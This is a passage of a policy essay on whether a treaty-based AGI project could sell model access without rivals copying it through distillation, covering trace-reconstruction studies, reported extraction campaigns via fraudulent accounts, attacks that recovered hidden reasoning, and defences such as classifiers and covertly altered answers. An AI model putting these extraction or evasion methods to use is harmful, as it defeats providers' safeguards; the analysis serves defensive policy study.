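Companies that sell access usually hide the full trace and show at most a short summary. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this protects the model. They trained a separate model to write a plausible trace from a question and the visible output, then fine-tuned students on these reconstructions. The teacher was GPT-5.4 mini, whose traces are hidden. The table gives some of the students' scores, in per cent. R1-Weak is a much smaller model that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

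| What the student trained on | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone | 68.4 | 13.0 | 27.6 |
| Reconstructed traces, made with R1's help | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 |
| Reconstructed traces, made with R1-Weak's help | 73.2 | 48.3 | 31.6 |
| R1-Weak's own traces | 63.2 | 48.8 | 19.7 |

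Training on reconstructed traces worked far better than training on answers alone, but the most striking comparison overstates the benefit. Llama scored 52.4% after training on the traces, almost forty points higher than after training on answers alone, largely because answer-only training had sharply lowered its score. The gain over the untrained Llama was about ten points.

The R1 results also cast some doubt on the claim that the closed model's ability had leaked. R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini, and anyone can download it. Students trained directly on R1's traces did as well on JEEBench as those trained on reconstructed traces, and Llama did better on MATH-500 with R1's traces. A copier who had R1 therefore had little need for the closed model. But when only R1-Weak was available, the reconstructed traces raised Qwen's scores by ten points on one test and twelve on the other.

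A joint project with a monopoly would leave outsiders closer to the second situation. If the best model they could download were much weaker than the project's, access to the project's answers would be worth more to them than access to a closed model is to a copier today. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to help most when the target is much stronger than the attacker's best alternative. They collected 10,000 answers for $173.28, and the student models kept improving with more answers.

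However, on a test of competition programming, Qwen gained nothing from GPT-5.4 mini's reconstructed traces and Llama got worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that traces written in the style of mathematical working are poorly suited to programming. *TraceForge* (2026) responds by writing traces in the style of the student's own model family instead of trying to recover the teacher's words.

*RECAST* (2026) treats a reconstructed trace as a proxy for the hidden one, and *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) cautions that a more accurate student does not prove that anyone has recovered the original reasoning. That hardly matters to a copier as long as the student improves, so a project can't rely on hiding its traces to protect its lead.

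### What the student has to bring

The 920 examples in the experiment by Hu and colleagues worked because the base model had already learned a great deal of mathematics. Before it was trained on any of R1's answers, it could solve 46.9% of AIME 2024 problems when given eight attempts at each. Distillation made it much more reliable at solving problems, many of which it could already solve in some attempts.

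Smaller students learn less from the same training material. DeepSeek trained its six models on the same R1 material, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) measured two of them on AIME 2024. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.7% and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.3%, compared with roughly 71% for the 32-billion-parameter model in the repeated runs. Student size also limits on-policy distillation. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) took a majority vote over each student's answers and found that training raised the share of correct votes from 0.656 to 0.792 for a 4-billion-parameter model but left it at 0.40 for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Larger students also come to resemble their teacher more closely, according to *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025).

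A stronger teacher doesn't always help. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gave the same student three teachers and measured how much of each teacher's advantage the student recovered, averaged over three mathematics tests. The student recovered 80% of the advantage of the weakest teacher, which scored 60.5%. It recovered only 26% of the advantage of the strongest, which scored 71.1%, and so ended up worse than it did with the weakest. With the third teacher, it recovered 9%. The student learned from the teachers' probabilities, which an outsider wouldn't have, so these percentages don't carry over directly. But they are a reason not to assume that access to a much better model produces a much better copy.

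Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that when a suitable teacher already exists, distillation is more efficient than ordinary training on data up to some amount of computing power, which grows with the size of the student. Beyond that point, ordinary training catches up. The researchers used full probabilities and no reasoning traces, so the threshold for a modern copying effort could be quite different.

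These experiments show that copying works for students well below the frontier, but none of them trained a frontier-sized student. According to CNAS, outsiders can't easily measure the effect at that scale because someone would have to train the same large model twice, with and without the teacher's answers, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

### New knowledge and missing skills

Researchers disagree about whether a teacher adds anything that the student could not already do. To test this they let a model try each problem many times. If its chance of solving a problem in one attempt is p, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

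1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If distillation only made the student more consistent, the student before distillation should catch up given enough attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a student distilled from R1 exceeded the limits of its base model, while models trained with reinforcement learning did not. It attributes this to new reasoning patterns the student learned from its teacher. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) think the cause is new knowledge. They fine-tuned a base model with 1.5 billion parameters on a teacher's correct solutions, using only problems the base model could already solve at least once in 256 tries. The fine-tuned model scored 68% on MATH-500, up from 60%,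 but the base model caught up when both had many tries. DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on 800,000 answers, stayed ahead. With 256 tries, it solved 70.0% of the 2025 AIME problems, against 56.7% for the base model.

The gap on AIME is four problems out of thirty, though results on MATH-500 showed the same pattern. DeepSeek's student had also seen at least 25 times as many examples, from a different teacher, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge as neatly as its design suggests. If Kim and colleagues are right, a copier has to collect answers about things its own model doesn't know, which takes more prompts and a good idea of what those things are.

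A model trained on another's answers mostly doesn't learn skills that the prompts never elicit. *Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) found that gains concentrated on the skills that the training examples emphasised, which fits the 2023 finding that imitation failed outside its training data. Someone who asks only about mathematics will get a model that is better at mathematics. A copier would have trouble transferring any ability of the project's model that no outsider had thought to ask about, or that the service refused to use.

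Students also inherit their teachers' faults, such as the needlessly long reasoning described in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026). According to the Frontier Model Forum, distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn little, if any, of their teacher's safety training. A follower's copy of the project's model might therefore be weaker than the original but more dangerous if misused.

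### Whether a student can pass its teacher, and ByteDance's ban

Imitation alone trains the student to match the teacher, because the matching loss is lowest when the student gives the same probabilities as the teacher, mistakes included. The student can do slightly better if the teacher's wrong answers are filtered out. R1 was right on 85.4% of the 920 problems that Hu and colleagues gave it, so a student that learned only from the correct answers would be imitating something better than R1's average attempt. To go much further, the student needs another source of improvement, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers or a stronger base model. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek calls distillation economical but expects that advances beyond the present limits will still need more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

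In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese internet company ByteDance, reportedly told staff at its AI division, Seed, not to distil any model from outside the company. According to a paraphrase of his remarks in the Chinese outlet LatePost, translated by the Chinese AI newsletter AI Under Heaven, he said that distillation essentially replicates what Claude can already do. A company that relied on it could keep closing the gap, he said, but would find it difficult to "truly surpass" the leader.

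The newsletter also gives a less idealistic explanation from The Information, a technology news outlet, which reported that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. ByteDance may have had both motives. The new rule extended the company's 2023 ban on distilling closed models, which it adopted after distilling from OpenAI's products. *The Economist* says that Zhang acknowledged giving up distillation was making ByteDance fall behind, and that the company has other revenue and can afford to offer inferior models for a while.

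That admission supports the claim that copying helps, because it comes from someone with a reason to play down the benefit. It also shows that a capable developer may choose not to copy, at least when it hopes to take the lead itself. The prospect of never overtaking would deter an outsider under the project's rules less, because a treaty would already forbid it to train a more capable model than the project's. If it only wanted a model nearly as good as the project's and under its own control, Zhang's argument would give it no reason to stop.

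## Whether access can be given without being copied

A treaty could ban the project's customers from training models on its models' answers. American AI companies' terms of service already ban rivals from doing this, but the companies say rivals have done it anyway, on a very large scale. The companies' attempts to stop it are the best evidence so far on whether a supplier can sell access to a model without helping customers copy it.

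### The copying campaigns

Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Yet in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said all three had gained access through resellers.

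MiniMax and Moonshot focused on programming and on agents that use tools. DeepSeek asked Claude for reasoning on many subjects and had it grade answers, which produced grades suitable for reinforcement learning. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Two more disclosures followed in September. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 customer requests on to Claude over ten days and had found a way to recover Claude's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar attempt in July to recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were central to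 the attempt, but it was not sure that all the operators were working together and did not say how often they succeeded.

| Disclosure | Period | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Not given | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Anthropic, September, reported by Tom's Hardware | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| OpenAI, September, reported by Tom's Hardware | Mainly two days in July | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

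These totals cover different periods and count different things, so they can't be meaningfully added. They are also the companies' own figures. As Toner told the Senate, the February total counts what Anthropic judged to be distillation. Anthropic can see the requests but has to infer what a rival did with the answers. It also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these firms and cites the campaigns as a reason for the chip export controls it already supported. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its K3 model by distillation.

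The US government has since endorsed the charge and extended it to three more firms, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. In a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that these firms and the three in Anthropic's February post had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said that distillation was the core of the six firms' development strategy.

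Some details of the advisory are hard to accept as written. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and then switched it off for more than two weeks, and in July Moonshot was already denying that K3 was a copy. Either Moonshot worked very fast or the agencies have overstated how much Fable 5 contributed to K3.

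Distillation also happens outside China. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls it an industry-standard technique and says that using closed APIs for it has long been a grey area. It notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, turned out to have been distilling from OpenAI. So the claim that some customers will copy does not depend on every accusation in the advisory being true. The Chinese firms had no permission to use Claude, so if Anthropic's accusations are true, refusing to serve them did not stop them.

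### Hiding the reasoning

Because reasoning traces are good training material, the companies have put most of their recent effort into hiding them. Some services also send the customer the full trace in encrypted form, and the customer's software returns it with the next request so the model can continue its work. In 2026, copiers and independent researchers found ways to make a model write out encrypted reasoning as plain text. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers tested services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and could no longer repeat the attack after the companies acknowledged their report.

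The companies responded by tying each trace to the conversation it came from. Anthropic restricted how traces can move between models, conversations and accounts. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026), OpenAI's service now discards the reasoning if anyone edits an earlier message, and checks what the model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning.

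OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the success rate for reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these figures.

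A determined copier might still collect some traces at these rates. If 0.2% of requests succeeded, a million attempts would yield about 2,000 traces, more than twice the 920 examples that Hu and colleagues used to improve their student model's mathematics. But the copier would have to pay for the attempts, and OpenAI would probably close the copier's accounts long before the millionth. Copying a model's abilities across many subjects would also take far more than 2,000 traces.

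OpenAI also measured what a copier loses without the traces. It trained some student models on what customers normally see (final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's tool use) and others on the exact traces as well. The students trained with the traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests, and an advantage remained after further reinforcement learning. Hiding the traces therefore reduces leakage, but a copier can still train on everything else, and the experiment measured only the extra benefit of the traces.

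Withholding reasoning traces also hurts honest users. O'Shei points out that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them because the trace is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. A government that let the project's agents work on its tax system would have the same complaint, and more reason than most customers to check what a foreign supplier's model was doing.

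### Refusing suspicious requests

Anthropic also screens requests with a two-stage classifier, a program trained to recognise attempts to extract reasoning. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company says that the resulting safeguards are about as robust as those that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons, and that fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests trigger them.

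Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gave "early evidence" that its new methods together had reduced the number of reasoning tokens copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), Anthropic said it had not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round all the new measures, and did not know how long the improvement would last.

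The estimate also covers only copiers that Anthropic had identified. If one of them switched to a method the company didn't recognise, it would appear to collect less even if it was collecting as much as before. And cutting a copier's data to a hundredth does not make its student model a hundred times worse. A hundredth of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be 130,000, which is thirteen times as many answers as Zhang and colleagues collected for their experiments on hidden traces. Those experiments used small student models and narrow tests, so the shortage would affect a frontier developer more.

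A false-positive rate of 0.1% is negligible for an individual, but it could mean up to five wrongly refused requests a day for a company whose agents send 5,000. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when the model has produced no answer. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* explains that the charge is meant to make repeated attempts expensive. An honest customer whose request the classifier has misread may also have to pay.

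A provider can limit access without refusing requests outright. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request as possible distillation, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's description of other measures, which made the model less effective at helping to develop frontier language models, for example at designing AI chips or the software for large training runs. These measures address leakage in which a developer gets help with its own research without copying any answers.

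Users objected because Anthropic did not tell them when it was applying this limit. The Next Web (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found the model did worse on work to make AI models run efficiently, and that open-source advocates and safety researchers complained. Within two days, Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible, but did not remove it. A project that wanted to withhold help with AI research would risk the same complaints.

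### Checking identities and limiting use

Copiers can't collect a model's answers directly if they can't open accounts. After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes that copiers had used most. It also looks for groups of accounts that seem to be run together. Hundreds of accounts sending variations of one request tens of thousands of times look like a single operation, even if the request is an ordinary one, such as help with data analysis. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often less than two hours after a campaign began. OpenAI took action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week in 2026.

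The large number of closures shows that the companies can find many of these accounts, but also that copiers can replace them cheaply. One network that Anthropic investigated ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Closing the whole network would have cut off some people who had only bought cheap access.

Usage caps alone do little to prevent copying. The accounts in the February disclosure averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could exceed, and those in OpenAI's July campaign averaged about four. Any cap low enough to stop a copier with thousands of accounts would make the service useless to everyone else. Anthropic therefore reserves its stricter limits for accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning, so the caps' effectiveness depends on how well it detects those accounts.

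A limit on a whole country's use would have a similar problem. If a country's ministries, hospitals and companies sent 10 million requests a day, the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure would amount to less than two days of normal use.

### Spoiling the answers

Instead of refusing to answer, a supplier can try to make its answers bad training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a method that does this while a model is writing. In the notation used earlier, T(v | c) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v in context c. The method changes the choice of each token by adding a second term, which in simplified form gives

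score(v) = log T(v | c) + λ · H(v | c)

Here H(v | c) estimates how much learning to write v in context c would harm a student. The owner computes it using a stand-in student of its own. The number λ sets how much weight this estimate gets. When λ is zero, the teacher writes as usual. As λ rises, the teacher becomes more likely to choose words that leave its answer usable but would harm a student trained on them.

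*Antidistillation Sampling* compares its method with a simpler way of making traces less useful, choosing words more randomly. Both methods make the teacher less accurate if the owner applies them strongly enough, so the fair test is how students do when the teachers are equally accurate. In a talk of the same title, the speaker said that when the teacher was right 80% of the time, students trained on its traces scored about 45% with the new method and 62% with ordinary random sampling.

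That is a substantial loss, but the traces still have some value. The altered traces mostly looked reasonable, but they contained strange intrusions, such as fragments of computer protocol in a sum about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expected that a copier could get round the method by filtering. The owner also has to guess what the copier's student model is like, and a defence tuned to the wrong model may do less harm to the copier's training.

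The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a more targeted version, in which companies subtly alter the answers they give to customers they suspect of copying. The agencies also say that the Chinese firms already test the quality of the answers they receive to detect such countermeasures. This approach is especially dangerous when the supplier suspects the wrong customer, because a researcher may rely on a subtly altered answer, whereas one whose request is refused can complain or go elsewhere.

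For a joint project, secret alteration would also undermine the agreement. A state that had given up its own frontier programme in return for access could never be sure that it was getting the real model. After one confirmed case, every state would have reason to doubt the service it was getting. Openly switching a suspect to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, avoids this problem, though it tells the suspect that its method has failed.

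### Recognising a copy afterwards

If prevention fails, the supplier might still identify a copy by its resemblance to the original. The blog weijinresearch describes a paper on extracting hidden reasoning that also examines whether recent open models had learned from three families of closed ones. The researchers compared how the models' behaviour changed under specific interventions and found signs of resemblance in two of the open models. They also stated that "the existence of distillation cannot be causally proven" by such comparisons.

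Two models can resemble each other for innocent reasons. People post AI answers online, and a developer that trains on web pages will pick some of them up without trying. One model can also inherit another's habits through a third model that somebody else distilled from the other. A resemblance might justify an inspection, but it would be weak evidence for expelling a state from a treaty. Outsiders also can't look for a resemblance if a state keeps its copy secret and never lets them test it.

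### What customers have to see

All these defences leave the model's output exposed. Someone who pays for a program written by a model has to receive the program, and can run it to see whether it works. A copier can do the same, keep the programs that work, and train another model on them without seeing the original model's reasoning.

Copiers can use the tasks a model writes as well as its answers. Anthropic says some copiers use Claude to produce tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. A student model can practise on these tasks without any of the teacher model's reasoning.

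An agent exposes still more, because it works on the customer's own files. The customer has to see which files it opened, which commands it ran and what it did when a test failed, if only to stop it from deleting something important. Much of the working in agentic programming consists of these actions, so the supplier can't hide it as it could in mathematics by showing only the answer.

The campaigns suggest that copiers value visible actions. MiniMax's campaign, by far the largest in the February disclosure, targeted agentic programming and tool use. The American agencies say that MiniMax also took written reasoning, so it evidently wanted more than the visible actions. Nobody has published an experiment that trains a frontier-sized student on visible actions alone, so it is hard to judge how much would still leak if the reasoning traces were perfectly secure.

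### What a single supplier could do

IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls the industry's own defences necessary but insufficient, and argues for targeted government action. A treaty body would have some advantages that no company has today.

The joint project would be the only source, so a copier it excluded could not buy access from a rival. The American agencies list models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI among the copiers' targets, and a copier that loses one of these suppliers can turn to another. The companies have begun to share signs of copying with each other, but each still sees only its own traffic. Some also sell through cloud providers, where protection can lag behind. OpenAI says its next step is to bring partner-hosted versions of its models up to the standard of its own service. The project could run every copy of its models itself and keep all the records in one place.

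The project would also depend less on revenue from selling access. Anthropic says that it has given up trillions of tokens of paid traffic to fight distillation, which a company short of revenue might not do. A monopoly financed by governments could turn customers away more easily, and could require inconvenient checks without losing customers to a competitor. But every outsider's legitimate work would then depend on one body's judgement of what looks suspicious.

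States could also vouch for their users. A company that sells access has to check for itself whether a new customer is a real business. The project could instead require each state in good standing to register the hospitals, firms and universities that use the service, verify that they exist, and take responsibility for how they use it. The project would then deal with perhaps one or two hundred governments, which can't disappear and return under another name. This would make it much harder for a private company to hide behind thousands of false accounts.

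Checking users' identities would do very little against a government that wanted to copy the models. Such a government could register its own engineers as hospital staff and supply genuine documents for them. To catch it, the project would have to examine what each user was asking, and few governments would let a foreign body read the requests of their tax offices and defence ministries. If the project agreed not to read them, it could not look for the patterns of requests that companies now rely on to detect copying.

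Serving specific applications instead of raw answers avoids much of this problem. A medical service that picks one of 1,000 possible findings reveals at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information per use. A written answer of 1,000 tokens would reveal a hundred times as much even if each token carried only one bit. The customer could also ask about anything, whereas a state that saved a million scans with their findings might train a good scan-reader but nothing more general.

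Services like this, whether for diagnosis, crop forecasts or translation, show that useful access doesn't always produce a follower. The project could even supply small specialised models to customers that need to work offline. CNAS notes that companies such as OpenAI already do something similar by offering tools for authorised distillation.

The method works badly for software, which is probably the service the more capable states would want most. The project could run its programming agents on its own computers and return only finished programs, so that customers never saw the intermediate steps. But customers would then have less chance to correct an agent partway through or notice that it had done something harmful. Anyone trying to copy the models could also still test the finished programs and train on them.

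A state with general access to such a service wouldn't have to send any suspicious requests. Its programmers could use the project's agents for their normal work while the government quietly kept the records. Moonshot's relay of almost 300,000 customer requests shows that a developer can collect a model's answers to questions that real people have asked for their own reasons. Anthropic could link that traffic to a network of fraudulent accounts, but a state in good standing would have genuine accounts, and the project would see only heavy use of the service the state had been promised.

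## Whether the threat of losing access would deter copying

A state in good standing might choose not to copy the project's models even if it could. Besides access to the models, good standing gives it a share of profits, trade in AI products and pledges about its sovereignty. Copying would put these at risk, and the copy would be somewhat worse than the model the state can already use.

### When copying does not pay

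Let B be the value of the benefits a state would lose if the project cut it off, G the value of having its own copy, and q the chance that the project detects the copying and acts on it. A state that weighs only expected gains and losses refrains if

q × B > G

Suppose the benefits of access are worth 100 and a copy is worth 40. Copying doesn't pay if the chance of detection is above 40%. If the project restricts its service to make copying harder, and the benefits fall to 60, the chance of detection has to be above 67% to deter copying.

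Restrictions therefore weaken the threat unless they also reduce what a copier gains. If the same restrictions cut the gain from 40 to 20, the threshold would be 33%, lower than before. Hiding reasoning traces may do this, since it hurts copiers more than it hurts most customers. Serving everyone an old model could strengthen or weaken the threat.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The simple version also overstates the penalty, because a copy can partly replace the project's service. Suppose the copy is worth 40 to a state that still has its benefits, but 80 to a state that has lost them. Being caught takes the state from 140 to 80, a loss of 60, so the threshold is 67% even without restrictions. Losing access is therefore the weakest part of the threat, which relies on benefits that a copy can't replace, such as profits and trade.

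The campaigns against American companies are poor evidence on whether the threat of losing access would deter copying, because the copiers had so little to lose. MiniMax and Moonshot risked only accounts they were not supposed to have. With B close to zero, copying is worthwhile at almost any rate of detection.

Prevention, rather than deterrence, has slowed these companies. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. People familiar with the matter said that better safeguards had since helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and had slowed Moonshot too. These delays suggest that the safeguards work, but they don't show that either company has decided to stop.

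### Companies that copy and governments that pay

A company that copies the project's models keeps most of the gain, while its whole country bears the loss of access. If the company gains 40 and bears only 5 of its country's loss of 100, the threat won't deter it even if it is certain to be caught. Its government would have to punish it under domestic law, but might prefer to have a successful AI industry.

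China's government has so far shown little interest in stopping its companies from copying American models. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents, which found that Beijing was encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. In July, American officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of this copying might amount to theft of intellectual property. According to an American official, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and was open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments.

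That is a defensible position, since distillation isn't illegal and China had signed nothing that forbade it. A government that had accepted a ban in exchange for benefits would have more reason to enforce the ban, but if it regarded distillation as normal, it would probably resolve any doubt about the rule in its companies' favour.

There would be plenty of doubt about whether copying had happened and who was responsible. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot attributes the improvement in its K3 model to changes in the model's architecture, and outsiders can't test that claim without seeing the training data. Even if people associated with Moonshot took part in the July campaign against OpenAI, that doesn't prove the company ordered it, let alone that the government did. If the project acted only on undisputed proof, q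 would be much lower than the chance of noticing something suspicious.

### Whether the project would carry out the threat

If the project has an 80% chance of detecting a copier but only a 50% chance of then cutting it off, q is 40%, which is no longer enough in the original example. The project would have good reason to hesitate before cutting off a copier. An expelled state no longer has anything to gain from obeying the limit on large training runs, and that limit matters more to the project than preventing copying does. The members would also lose trade with the expelled state, and they would lose more if it were large. Large states are also the best equipped to copy.

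MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought requires a two-thirds vote to rule on a state's good standing, which adds to the doubt about whether the threat would deter copying. If votes match equity exactly, the nine founding members together barely reach two-thirds, and the United States can block any ruling by itself. The draft doesn't specify what happens when a vote falls short. If the state keeps its standing, a state that copies is safe as long as the United States protects it. If the state loses its standing, the United States can shut out any state by refusing to vote for it, which makes good standing much less dependable.

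A smaller penalty could deter copying better than expulsion if the project were more willing to impose it. Suppose a state would gain 40 from copying, would certainly be detected, and receives benefits worth 100 from the project. With a 30% chance of expulsion, it would lose 30 on average, which is less than it gains. With a 90% chance of losing half its benefits, it would lose 45 on average, which is more. Suspending a state's share of profits for a few years might therefore be a stronger threat than ending the relationship.

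The penalty also has to depend on what the copier does. In July, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that covert, industrial-scale distillation amounting to theft would put sanctions "on the table", along with the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. In November, a separate American rule began restricting the computing power that overseas data centres can rent to companies based in China. Losing access to this computing power is a heavy loss that a copied model can't make up for. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all such access.

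But the rule covers companies because of where they are based, whether or not they have copied anything, so it gives them no reason to stop copying. The Commerce Department will consider requests for permission case by case, and the rule could become a deterrent if the department favoured companies that had given up distillation.

### Copying as insurance

A state that fears losing its benefits through no fault of its own has less to gain from good behaviour. It might be wrongly accused, caught up in a dispute among the members, or cut off without warning, as Anthropic's foreign customers were when the US government suspended Claude Fable 5.

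Suppose the state for which a copy is worth 80 once the other benefits are gone sees a one-in-five chance of losing benefits worth 100 whatever it does. If it doesn't copy, it can expect 80 on average. If it copies, it still has a copy worth 80 even if it is certain to be caught. No detection system can deter this state, because the worst result of copying is as good as the average result of not copying. Without the one-in-five risk, a detection rate above 67% would deter it.

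The project could reduce this fear by promising a notice period, an independent hearing and continued service for hospitals during a dispute, but each would also give a real copier more time to collect answers.

### What the draft treaty leaves out

Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the threat of losing access wouldn't apply to copying, because a state stays in good standing as long as it avoids unauthorised large training runs and aggression. Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the same note as posted on a discussion forum, doesn't address distillation in any of its twelve footnotes either.

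Most distillation would fall far below the limit on training. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Fine-tuning a model with a trillion parameters on 6.4 billion tokens, the estimated size of R1's set of examples, takes about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The limit of 10^27 is about 26,000 times higher. The copier also needs a base model, but it may train one with up to 10^27 FLOP without permission.

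The ban on "cyber attacks or other aggressive action" might cover a campaign that used thousands of fraudulent accounts, but it probably wouldn't cover a ministry that saved answers it had paid for. The ban protects member countries, and the draft doesn't say whether it also covers harm to the project itself.

A clause on distillation would have to define the forbidden act. A ban on any training on answers from the project's models would cover a ministry's small translation model, and perhaps any model trained on web data that included text the project's models had written. The clause could instead forbid models that scored above a set level on agreed tests, but a state could keep such a model secret. To enforce a cap on the number of the project's answers in a training set, inspectors would have to read the training data. The drafters would also have to decide whether using the project's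 models to do AI research counted as copying.

A clause withdrawing access for copying would have to specify whose copying counts. Few governments could guarantee that none of their companies would train on purchased logs. They could more easily promise to make this illegal, investigate complaints and give the project access to the suspect's records, and the project could check whether they had done so. The clause would also need a standard of proof and someone other than the accuser to apply it.

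Finally, the clause would have to cover the copy itself. If a detected copier had to delete it, the copier would lose both the benefits and the copy, and the threshold in the original example would fall from 40% to 29% (40 divided by 140). But a file is easy to hide, and the draft treaty doesn't bind a state that has lost its standing, so that state could publish the copied weights without breaking any further promise.

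### What happened when states shared nuclear technology

Governments have tried a similar exchange before. Under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, the United States supplied other countries with research reactors, fuel and training for civilian use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 broadened the exchange. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections, while Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and called for wide sharing of equipment and knowledge.

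Article V resembles API access more closely. It promised these states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excluded research costs. At the time, engineers hoped to use such explosions to dig canals and harbours. Since the treaty also forbade handing over the devices, the nuclear powers would have had to carry out the explosions themselves. Nothing came of the offer, partly because the explosions proved to have little practical use.

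It is hard to know how much the sharing of nuclear technology restrained countries from building weapons. H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), a review forum on the history of international security, finds that the history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is more complicated than the usual account of a bargain over technology and disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union also worked together, for less than noble reasons, to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

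India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply it with a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water for the reactor, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and used it in a nuclear test in May 1974, which it called a peaceful explosion. The agreements had not defined "peaceful" precisely enough to settle whether the test violated them, and a loosely worded ban on distillation would invite the same kind of defence.

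Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for sales. In 1978 the United States began to require inspections at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied, and the group adopted the same rule in 1992 (Miller, 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). The equivalent for AI would be to inspect all of a state's large data centres as well as its use of the project's service.

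### The dispute over civilian nuclear help

Scholars disagree about whether civilian nuclear assistance contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the odds. Fuhrmann concluded that every form of nuclear assistance carries some risk of proliferation.

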